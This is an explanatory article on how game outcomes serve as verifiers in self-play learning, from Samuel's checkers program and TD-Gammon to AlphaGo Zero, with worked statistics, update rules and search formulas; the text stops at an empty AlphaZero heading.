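# Game outcomes as exact verifiers in self-play, from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

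## What does the result of a game prove about the players?

Self-play is training in which a program plays a game against itself or copies of itself and learns from the results. In 1959, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described an IBM program he had written that learned to play better checkers than he did in eight or ten hours of machine time. The reference entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* calls it the first machine learning system to receive public recognition. Programs that learned through self-play have since overtaken the best human players at backgammon, chess, Go, poker and Stratego.

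Self-play training is possible because of the game outcome, which is the win, loss, draw or score that the rules assign when a game ends. The outcome takes almost no effort to obtain and is never a matter of opinion. But it contains less information than it seems to, and most problems with self-play come from inferring more from it than it supports.

### Some terms, with two small games

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a line wins. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise pick an empty square at random" is a complete but weak policy. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value function is a learned estimate of the expected outcome from a position. A value of 0.3 means that play from that position is estimated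 to end, on average, somewhat better than a draw.

The game is zero-sum. One side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so a single number describes the outcome for both. It is also a game of perfect information. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a game in which only one player moves at a time and each player knows the current position and everything that led to it. Go also fits this definition. Texas hold'em poker is a game of imperfect information because the players cannot see each other's cards.

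With perfect information, one can work backwards to find the result when both sides play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, suppose X holds the top left and top middle squares, O holds the centre, and O is to move. Five of O's six moves leave the top right corner open, and X wins at once by taking it, so each is worth +1 to X. The remaining move takes that corner and leads to a draw if both sides then play well, so it is worth 0. O chooses the move with the smallest value, so the position is worth 0. Repeating this calculation back to the empty board, with X always choosing the maximum and O the minimum, gives the minimax value of the game, which is 0, a draw.

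Rock-paper-scissors is simpler to state and in one respect harder. The players choose simultaneously, so neither knows the other's choice, and this alone makes it a game of imperfect information. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. This nontransitive cycle leaves no single best choice. Suppose a policy chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Its average payoff is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative, and an opponent who knows the policy can win on average by playing the corresponding move. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3. Choosing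 evenly at random therefore guarantees an average of 0, and no policy guarantees more, so 0 is the game's minimax value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value if the players may randomise.

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent: always paper, for instance, against somebody who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as

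u_i(π_i\*, π_−i\*) ≥ u_i(π_i, π_−i\*) for every policy π_i,

where u_i is the payoff of player i, the stars mark the equilibrium policies and −i stands for everyone except player i. Two people who both choose evenly at random in rock-paper-scissors are in equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy has a further use, since it secures at least the minimax value on average whoever sits opposite.

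### Why the outcome is a cheap and exact check

A referee program establishes who won by keeping a copy of the board, checking that each move is legal, making the move and testing whether the game is over. For noughts and crosses, that means at most nine moves, with eight lines to inspect after each. The work grows with the length of the game played, not with the number of possible games. Refereeing a single game of checkers takes a few dozen steps, whereas Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve some 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond.

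In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) says board games suit research on learning partly because a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves, the end of the game and the result. A program can therefore generate its own training data for as long as it has computing time. No expert has to label the data, which saves money and also keeps experts' mistakes out of it. Tesauro points out that experts in backgammon and Othello came to regard as errors several beliefs they had once held almost unanimously; a program trained on their earlier labels would have learned those errors.

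The outcome is an exact check only if the game finishes. In Samuel's experiments, games stopped after at most 70 moves. If neither side had won by then, the outcome was the program's estimate of which side was ahead.

### Four claims that one win seems to support

People who watch a program win a game tend to slide between statements of quite different strength:

- This player won this game.
- This player usually beats that opponent.
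- This player does well against every opponent.
- This move was correct.

The referee verifies only that the player won. The rest is inference.

Deciding whether a player usually beats a particular opponent requires ordinary statistics. Suppose a program wins 60 games out of 100, with no draws. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049, and the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.049, which runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. This interval barely excludes an even match, and an exact test does not exclude one at the 5% level, because two equal players would produce a split of 60 to 40 or wider, in either direction, 5.7% of the time. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so estimating a win rate near one half to within five percentage points takes about 380 games, and to within one point about 9,600.

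Programs can play many more games against each other than against people. Tesauro notes that tests against human masters usually run to a few dozen games. After 40 games with no draws, the margin of error on the win rate is still about 15 percentage points either way.

The formula also assumes that the games are independent and the conditions fair. Two programs that never randomise will play the same game every time they start from the same position, so a hundred results give no more evidence than one. Samuel got some variety by forcing one side through the seven possible first moves in turn. Moving first can also distort the count, so a fair test has to swap sides. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) had a computer play noughts and crosses at random on both sides, and the opening player came out ahead by about two to one, even though the game is a draw when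 both sides play perfectly.

Playing more games against one opponent reduces the uncertainty about that pairing, but it can't establish that a player does well against every opponent. Suppose one player always chooses rock and the opponent always chooses scissors. After a million games, the first player's win rate is 100% and the statistical error is negligible, yet that player would lose every game against someone who always chooses paper. Results against a single opponent can even rank players in the wrong order. On average, nobody can beat a player who chooses evenly at random, but that player wins only a third of its games against scissors and so looks much worse than the one who always chooses rock.

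In larger games the same thing happens less visibly, because a given opponent steers play into only some of the possible positions. Michie observed that learning takes far longer against random play than against an expert or any other stereotyped opponent, who confines the learner to a small part of the tree of possible games. The rest of the tree goes untested. A varied set of opponents helps, but someone looking for a weakness in the policy won't play like an opponent picked at random from that set. The claim about every opponent depends on how the policy does against its best response, the strategy that scores highest against it. The policy's exploitability is how much it loses to that strategy, relative to the value of the game.

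In games of perfect information, a correct move can reasonably be defined as one that does not lower the minimax value for the player who makes it. In the earlier example, O had to block the top right corner. If O takes the bottom left corner instead and X misses the winning square, O can complete the diagonal and win, even though O's move was a blunder. Showing that it was a blunder requires examining continuations that did not occur, which is easy here but takes a great deal of computation in a serious game. Samuel relied on human authority instead. He had the program follow recorded games and computed (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the recorded one and H is the number that it rated above. This measures agreement with masters, who can be wrong. The scoring formulas that he tried for one version of the program ranged from 0.2 to about 0.6.

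The public games of Samuel's program later showed how much the four claims can differ. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM's newsletter described as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. According to Schaeffer, Nealey's tournament record never justified that description, and he didn't win the state title until 1966. The entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* still states that the program beat one of America's best players. In a six-game rematch in 1963, Nealey won one game and the other five were draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, four against each.

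The program's win is the only part of the famous game's story that nobody has had to revise. The play was also worse than reported at the time. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey gave up the last guard on his back row. Nine moves later the program made a move that the original notes praised as a masterstroke but that threw the win away. Nealey missed the drawing reply, and afterwards he wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep".

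### One result, dozens of moves

The outcome of a game does not show a program which of its moves it should change to improve. Tesauro calls this the problem of temporal credit assignment, which is how to divide the credit or blame for a delayed reward among all the decisions that led to it. The checkers games in Samuel's first series of tests averaged 68 moves, 34 to a side. A result of win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, and a learner with no other feedback must use it to judge all 34 decisions.

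The crudest solution is to treat every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. Michie built a matchbox machine that did this. It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can meet in noughts and crosses, and each box held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator shook the box for the current position and played the move whose colour rolled to the front. Each box used in the game gained three beads of the colour played after a win, gained one after a draw, and lost one after a defeat.

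Michie reasoned that later moves were probably more responsible for the result, so he put four beads per move in the opening box and only one per move in the boxes for the machine's fourth turn. The opening box held beads for three moves, twelve in all, and a win raised the chance of repeating the chosen move from 1/3 to 7/15. In a late box with three beads, one for each move, a win raised that chance from 1/3 to 2/3.

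This scheme punishes good moves when a later mistake loses the game, and rewards bad ones when the opponent errs. Over many games these errors should roughly cancel if each result changes the policy only a little. They did not cancel completely in a computer version of the experiment, where two runs against a random opponent both stopped short of infallible play. Michie thought the adjustments had almost certainly been too strong, so that the program formed preferences among moves too early and never entirely lost them. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games.

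Checkers has far too many positions to give each one a box. Samuel's program instead scored positions with a weighted sum of 16 features, drawn from a list of 38, plus a term for the advantage in pieces. It looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and carried the scores back by the minimax rule. If the resulting score differed from the one the formula had given a turn earlier, the program adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. It could therefore learn before the game ended, and about 20 of the 68 moves in a typical game led to a change. Letting the formula correct itself was risky, because a formula that only counted the squares on the board would give the same score every turn and need no correction, yet be useless for play. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the piece-advantage term by hand.

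Samuel had the program play as two players, Alpha, which adjusted its formula after every move, and Beta, which kept the same formula for a whole game. Game outcomes determined what happened to Alpha's formula. If Alpha won, Beta adopted it. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the formula's leading weight to zero, on the assumption that Alpha was on the wrong track. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12. An equal player would do at least that well about 29% of the time, and because both formulas kept changing, the score did not measure the win rate of one fixed player. Samuel recognized that Beta might adopt a worse formula after a lucky win, so for the second series he required Alpha to win a majority of games first.

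Samuel also found that his program was crediting the wrong positions. It ignored small differences between its scores, so it learned mostly from positions that allowed a spectacular move and overlooked the quiet preparation that had made the move possible. To fix this, he let the differences accumulate over several moves until they were large enough to count, then corrected the formula for the position at the start of that stretch. This worked well in practice, but it could credit a position too early in the game, and Samuel wrote that nobody had yet devised a precise way to assign credit correctly.

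## Why did learning from self-play succeed first in backgammon?

In 1988 Richard Sutton published the temporal-difference algorithm TD(λ), a general version of Samuel's idea of correcting one score by a later one. Gerald Tesauro of IBM then applied it to backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, began with random moves, learned by playing itself, and within a few years was close to the level of the best human players. The success surprised Tesauro, who writes in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992) that he expected training on the whole game to give him only a reference point for judging more sensible methods.

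Backgammon is a dice race in which two players each move 15 pieces in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their pieces off the end wins. A piece alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more pieces on a point block the opponent from landing there. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken off any pieces wins a gammon, worth double. Players can also double the stakes during the game. There are 21 possible dice combinations and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one more turn ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. Chess-style deep search was therefore impractical, and a program had to judge positions well with little or no search.

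### How TD-Gammon learned

TD-Gammon's value function was a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input was 198 numbers describing the board. For each of the 24 points, four numbers per colour encoded how many pieces stood there, one each for the cases of one, two and three pieces and a fourth for any beyond three. The remaining six recorded the pieces waiting to re-enter after a hit, the pieces already off the board, and whose turn it was. Tesauro called this approach "knowledge-free", which is slightly generous. *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that the layout already gave separate inputs to a blot (a single piece, which can be hit) and a blocked point (two or more pieces, where the opponent can't land).

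The network had four outputs, which estimated the probabilities of an ordinary win for White (p₁), a White gammon (p₂), an ordinary win for Black (p₃) and a Black gammon (p₄). White's expected payoff was then

p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄.

For example, estimates of 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10 gave White an expected gain of 0.25 points. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could reach with its roll and picked the one with the best expected payoff for the side to move. It chose moves this way for both sides and never experimented with a move it had scored lower.

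After each move, the program compared its new prediction with the previous one and changed the weights. For a single output, the rule is

w_(t+1) − w_t = α (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) Σ_(k=1 to t) λ^(t−k) ∇_w Y_k.

Here w_t is the weights at step t, Y_t is the prediction for the position at that step, and α is a small constant that sets the size of the weight changes. The gradient ∇_w Y_k measures how the prediction for an earlier position k changes with each weight. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the current error is used to adjust predictions for earlier positions. When the game ends, the actual result z replaces Y_(t+1).

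Suppose that the predictions for three successive positions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and that the player then wins, so that z = 1. The errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Ignoring the small changes to the weights during the game, the total correction credited to the first position is 0.1 + 0.2λ + 0.2λ²:

| λ | Calculation | Total credited to the first position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 | 0.25 |
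| 1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 | 0.5 |

The program multiplies this total by α and by the first position's gradient to get the change in the weights. With λ = 1, the total is the result minus the first prediction, so the program adjusts every prediction directly toward the outcome, much as Michie's matchbox machine adjusted every box it had used. With λ = 0, the program adjusts each prediction only toward the next one, and the outcome takes many games to influence the early moves. Tesauro used λ = 0.7. In a few trials, larger values seemed to make the program worse and smaller ones made little difference.

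Samuel had to fix his piece-advantage term by hand because his program could otherwise have avoided errors by giving every position the same score. The final comparison with z also removes this danger, since a network that did so would still have an error at the end of the game.

### From random moves to master play

The untrained networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. Their games against themselves could last thousands of moves, versus 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games they had learned to hit blots, protect their own pieces and build blocking points. The best network given only the raw board had 40 hidden units (intermediate elements that combine the inputs) and trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool. It also split 10,000 games evenly with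 Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

Tesauro also trained networks of the same design on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had chosen the best move. The expert-trained networks chose the preferred move more often than the self-taught networks on 500 test positions, but they played worse. The best of them won 59.4% against Gammontool and lost to the best self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games, a gap far too large for chance. Ranking the networks by agreement with experts, the measure Samuel had used, would have put the weaker player first. Tesauro suggests that a network imitating an expert gets into complicated positions it can't handle, whereas one that learns from its own games practices the positions its own style produces.

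The networks needed roughly as many training games as one would expect given how little information each game provides. Tesauro estimated one bit per game, or two with gammons, and assumed that several thousand weights each needed four to eight bits of precision. That implies tens of thousands of games. The networks took between 50,000 and 200,000, depending on their size.

For the versions that challenged leading players, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which included the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit. From version 2.0, the program also looked ahead to the opponent's reply. Tesauro reports the first three results below, and *Applications and Case Studies* reports the fourth.

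| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |
| 3.0 | Neil Kazaros | 20 | +6 |

These results come from too few games to confirm the steady progress they suggest. Every game is won by at least one point, so the standard deviation between evenly matched players is at least one point per game. After 40 games, the 95% margin of error on the average is therefore at least ±0.31 points. Luck alone could account for the improvement from version 1.0, which lost about 0.25 points per game, to version 2.1, which lost 0.025.

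### Rollouts, and a change in the opening

Rollouts of single moves gave better evidence. In a rollout, an analyst sets up the position after each candidate move, and a program plays it to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls. The move with the best average result counts as correct. Without doubling, nearly every game is worth one or two points, so 5,000 games bring the standard error of each average below 0.03 points.

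Rollouts can be reliable even when the program makes mistakes while playing out the games. Experts had found that Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that played below expert level, usually gave reliable rollouts in positions without too much contact between the two sides. This is probably because the same flawed player handles both sides after each candidate move, so many of its mistakes affect the average results of both moves similarly. Rollouts by intermediate programs were less reliable for doubling decisions, which depend on how good a position is and not just on which of two is better. TD-Gammon was much stronger, so experts almost always trusted its rollouts, both for choosing moves and for doubling.

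Those rollouts changed how people open the game. For 30 years, experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always used the 1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This "slot" leaves a lone piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point next turn. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few leading players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

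The tournament results matter because TD-Gammon's rollouts are not an independent check on its play. A rollout shows which move does better when TD-Gammon plays the rest of the game for both sides, so a systematic error in the program could affect both its choice of move and the rollout. Still, the later comparisons agree with the match results. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, Tesauro reported in 2002 that extensive rollouts showed version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving pieces and a "slight edge" in doubling.

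### What made backgammon suitable

*Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (Pollack and Blair, 1996) pointed out that temporal-difference learning had so far produced nothing comparable in other games. That would be odd if the algorithm alone explained TD-Gammon's success. Tesauro gave much of the credit to backgammon.

Tesauro's best-known explanation is that the dice force exploration by repeatedly putting both sides in positions that neither would have chosen. In a game without chance, a program that always plays the move it rates highest may see only a narrow range of positions. It can then settle on a terrible strategy, and its games against itself won't reveal the problem because its predictions are right in those games.

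Dice also help ensure that the game ends. Pieces move only forward unless the opponent hits them, so even two random players eventually finish and produce a result to learn from. In a deterministic game, random players might move their pieces back and forth forever unless the rules forbid it.

The dice also make backgammon's value function smoother. Moving one piece by one point usually changes the probability of winning only slightly. In chess, the true value of a position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn can change which. A smooth function should be easier to learn for a network that generalises from similar positions.

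Tesauro's examination of the early training games suggested a further advantage. The networks first learned simple rules such as "blots are bad" and "points are good", which give each feature a fixed value whatever else is on the board. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can express these rules, and in backgammon they are enough to play better than a typical human beginner. The networks learned context-dependent rules later. For instance, holding the 7 point is useful early in the game but a liability once the other pieces have passed it.

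The network's estimates were also better for choosing moves than their accuracy would suggest. They were commonly off by about 10%, while the best move was often better than the alternatives by 1% or less. But the candidate moves from a position lead to similar positions, so the errors in their estimates tend to be similar and cancel when the moves are compared. Tesauro gives the example of two moves whose true winning probabilities are 0.846 and 0.840. Estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are far off but still select the better move, while the much more accurate estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 select the worse one.

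### Learning without temporal differences

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself by replacing TD(λ) with about the simplest learning method available. They began with a network of 3,980 weights, all set to zero, and called it the champion. At each step they added random noise to the weights to make a challenger, and the two networks played pairs of games with the same dice rolls, changing sides between games. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. In an earlier version, the challenger had replaced the champion outright, and worse challengers kept taking over by luck. As training went on, Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five wins out of six and then seven out of eight.

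This procedure, called hill-climbing, makes no predictions and does not divide credit among moves. Still, after 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players from this work reached about 45%. At first, only one of ten repeat runs with the same schedule produced a competitive player, but all ten did once Pollack and Blair raised the standard for beating the champion in response to the challengers' success rate.

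Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was not essential, and that its success came mostly from self-play and the dynamics of backgammon. Self-play gives a network an opponent of the right strength at every stage. In their tests, networks that trained against any of three fixed opponents did worse than those that trained against themselves. They also played out positions from their network's games 200 times each and found that, while the two sides were still in contact, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. An early blunder therefore rarely decides the game. Finally, they argued that the dice stop two copies of a program from settling into a routine, such as always playing for a draw, in which neither exposes the other's weaknesses.

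Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that the hill-climbing players were much weaker than his. He tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The one with 20 hidden units, as many as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between winning 56% and winning 40–45% of games against Pubeval was about 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best result was 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the network effectively computed a weighted sum. Pubeval also uses weighted sums, so a method that could exploit the hidden units should have been able to beat it.

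Tesauro is right about the difference in strength, which undermines the claim that the two methods reached similar levels. But his diagnosis fits his own account of why backgammon is easy to start learning. If a weighted sum of the raw board already gives respectable play, then even random changes filtered by wins and losses can find one, and TD(λ) matters for the improvement after that. Both experiments kept the dice, so neither measured their effect directly.

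### Self-play without dice

Tesauro cites earlier work on checkers and Go as evidence of what happens without dice. Samuel made several largely unsuccessful attempts to have his checkers program learn from both sides of a game before he split it into Alpha and Beta. Even then, he needed a way to jolt Alpha out of bad formulas.

The evidence from Go is less direct. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski worried that a network that always played its preferred move would get stuck in a poor strategy. In theory, the network playing White should learn to exploit the habits of the network playing Black and so force it to change, but they were not confident this would happen in practice, so they had the network choose moves at random, with higher probabilities for moves it rated more highly. AlphaZero later varied its play partly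 by adding random noise to its search.

Adding randomness to Go did not make it easy to learn. A plain network much like Tesauro's needed 659,000 games on a small nine-by-nine board before it could narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. A network designed for Go did the same after 3,000 games of self-play. It applied the same pattern detectors all over the board and learned to predict who would own each point at the end, instead of only the final score. Go's lack of dice was therefore at most part of the difficulty. Tesauro guessed that a weighted sum of the raw board would be much less useful in Go, where the value of a stone depends heavily on the stones around it.

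In these experiments, the same Go network soon improved faster when it trained against Wally than when it trained through self-play. After about 2,000 games, however, it began to specialise in beating Wally, and its results against a stronger commercial program, The Many Faces of Go, got worse.

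## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from wins and losses alone?

Twenty years after TD-Gammon, the strongest Go program still needed human games to start its training. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The company DeepMind built this program, AlphaGo, around two neural networks. It trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each move, to predict the moves people had played in 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it through self-play. It trained a value network to predict the winners of the self-play games. AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

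The next program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and never saw a human game. It learned from the results of its own games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. TD-Gammon had used each prediction to correct the one before it. AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead before every training move and used what it found to correct its choice of moves.

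### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. Given a position, the network produces p, a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), and v, an estimate between −1 and 1 of the final result for the player to move. Training repeats five steps:

1. In each position, the program runs a tree search guided by the network. The search produces a second set of move probabilities, π.
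2. The program plays a move drawn from π, for each side in turn, until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner. The result z is 1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move, and −1 for the other positions.
4. The program adjusts the network's weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in later games.

The adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss:

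l = (z − v)² − π·log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, −π·log p, is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities π and the network's move probabilities p. It is the negative sum, over all moves, of the search's probability times the logarithm of the network's probability, and it is smallest when p equals π. The last term penalises large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its games, and k is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero).

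Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and predicts a result of 0.2. The search returns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the player to move goes on to win, which counts as a result of 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's is about 1.48, and it would fall to 0.94 if the two matched exactly. Training therefore raises the network's score for the second move, lowers its scores for the other two and moves its predicted result towards 1.

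Every position in a game has the final result as its target for v, which corresponds to λ = 1 in TD-Gammon's rule, so the result has to be right. Human scoring rules can leave the result undefined when play stops before the territory boundaries are settled, so Silver and colleagues scored training games by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position. To save time, the program also resigned when its evaluation of the game fell below a threshold. In those games z came from the program's own evaluation, as in Samuel's unfinished checkers games. The researchers switched off resignation in 10% of games to measure how often that evaluation was wrong, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won.

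### How the search divides its effort

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more effort on moves that look promising. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once. The search then adds the position to the tree, adds one visit to every move on the path, and updates each move's average value, counting a good result for one side as a bad one for the other. The original AlphaGo also used quick playouts to the end of the game to evaluate positions, but AlphaGo Zero used only the network's value estimate, v.

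At each position s on the way down, the search selects the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average value of the positions examined after that move, P is the prior probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The sum is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c controls how much weight the search gives to moves it has examined little.

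Take c = 1.5 and a position with 100 visits, so that the square root is 10:

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 80 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.11 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.55 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 11 ≈ 0.14 | 0.69 |

The search selects B, even though the network initially rated A six times as likely. If both averages stayed the same and the search chose no third move, B would get 13 simulations in a row before A's total was higher again. If the new positions turned out badly, B's average would fall and the search would return to A sooner.

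In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then set π from the visit counts. For the first 30 moves of a game, each move's probability was its share of the visits. Visit counts are a safer guide than average values because a move can have a high average after two or three lucky evaluations, but it gets hundreds of visits only if it keeps looking good as the search goes deeper.

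### Why the network can learn from the search

A search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it examines the replies. Silver and colleagues measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds. Training p to match π teaches the network part of what the search found, so the next search starts from better guesses and can go further with the same number of simulations.

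The search also eases the credit assignment problem that Samuel faced. The result of a game of Go still provides at most one bit of information about the whole game, but the search provides a separate training target for each position. If the search gave a move a high probability, the network learns to do the same, even when a mistake 50 moves later lost the game.

These extra targets are not independent evidence, though, because the search gets its values from v, which is learned from the results of earlier games. If the network consistently misjudges some type of position, the search can repeat the error and train p on it. The rules directly score only the game results and the finished positions that the search reaches. Those finished positions probably matter a great deal early in training, when v is close to noise, because the search can find real wins and losses near the end of a game,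 and better estimates can then spread backwards to earlier positions.

Playing an equally strong opponent keeps the results informative. A beginner who plays only against a master loses every time, so z is always −1, and a network could predict that perfectly without using the board position. The result of an evenly matched game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side has a 99% chance of winning carries about 0.08 bits. In self-play both sides have the same ability at every stage, so the network has to use the position to predict the winner. Pollack and Blair had seen the same advantage in backgammon.

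### Noise in place of dice

Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero needed another source of variety. Drawing its first 30 moves at random from π provided some of it. The program also added random noise to the priors at the start of every search:

P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

The noise η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities. Silver and colleagues used a parameter of 0.03, which puts most of the noise on a few moves at a time. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.051, roughly fifty times higher. The search will then probably explore a move it would otherwise skip.

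A backgammon player has to play the roll the dice give, whereas noise in the prior only leads the search to examine a move. If the search finds strong replies to that move, its average value falls and the search shifts to other moves.

AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard against getting worse. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. Samuel, and later Pollack and Blair, had also tightened their tests to make lucky passes less likely.

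### Results in Go

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Network size, in residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Opponent in a 100-game match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

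A residual block is a group of network layers whose output the network adds to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, lost all 100 games to AlphaGo Zero, even though it used 48 of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, and AlphaGo Zero used four. A player with a true win rate of 96% would win all 100 games less than 2% of the time, so AlphaGo Zero was almost certainly the stronger of the two.

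AlphaGo Master was a tougher opponent, having won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same training algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 with two hours a side. That result agrees with the ratings from a separate tournament at five seconds a move, in which AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead gave it an expected win rate of about 87%.

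AlphaGo Zero's win over Master does not isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs also differed in their features and training. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted 60.4% of human moves, more than any previous network, and was also better than the self-taught network at predicting who would win professional games. Yet the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Tesauro had found the same reversal in backgammon.

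Self-play supplied better data, but a good part of the improvement over the earlier AlphaGo came from a network design that could make better use of it. The researchers trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, so that only the design differed. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, even though it made move prediction slightly less accurate.

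AlphaGo Zero had some help beyond wins and losses. It could simulate moves using the rules of Go, and its network matched the grid of the board. The researchers also used Go's symmetries to rotate and reflect positions, and they automatically tuned the search settings for strong play. None of this specified which moves were good. In training, the program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor new variants. Surprisingly, it learned ladders late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

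### AlphaZero in three games

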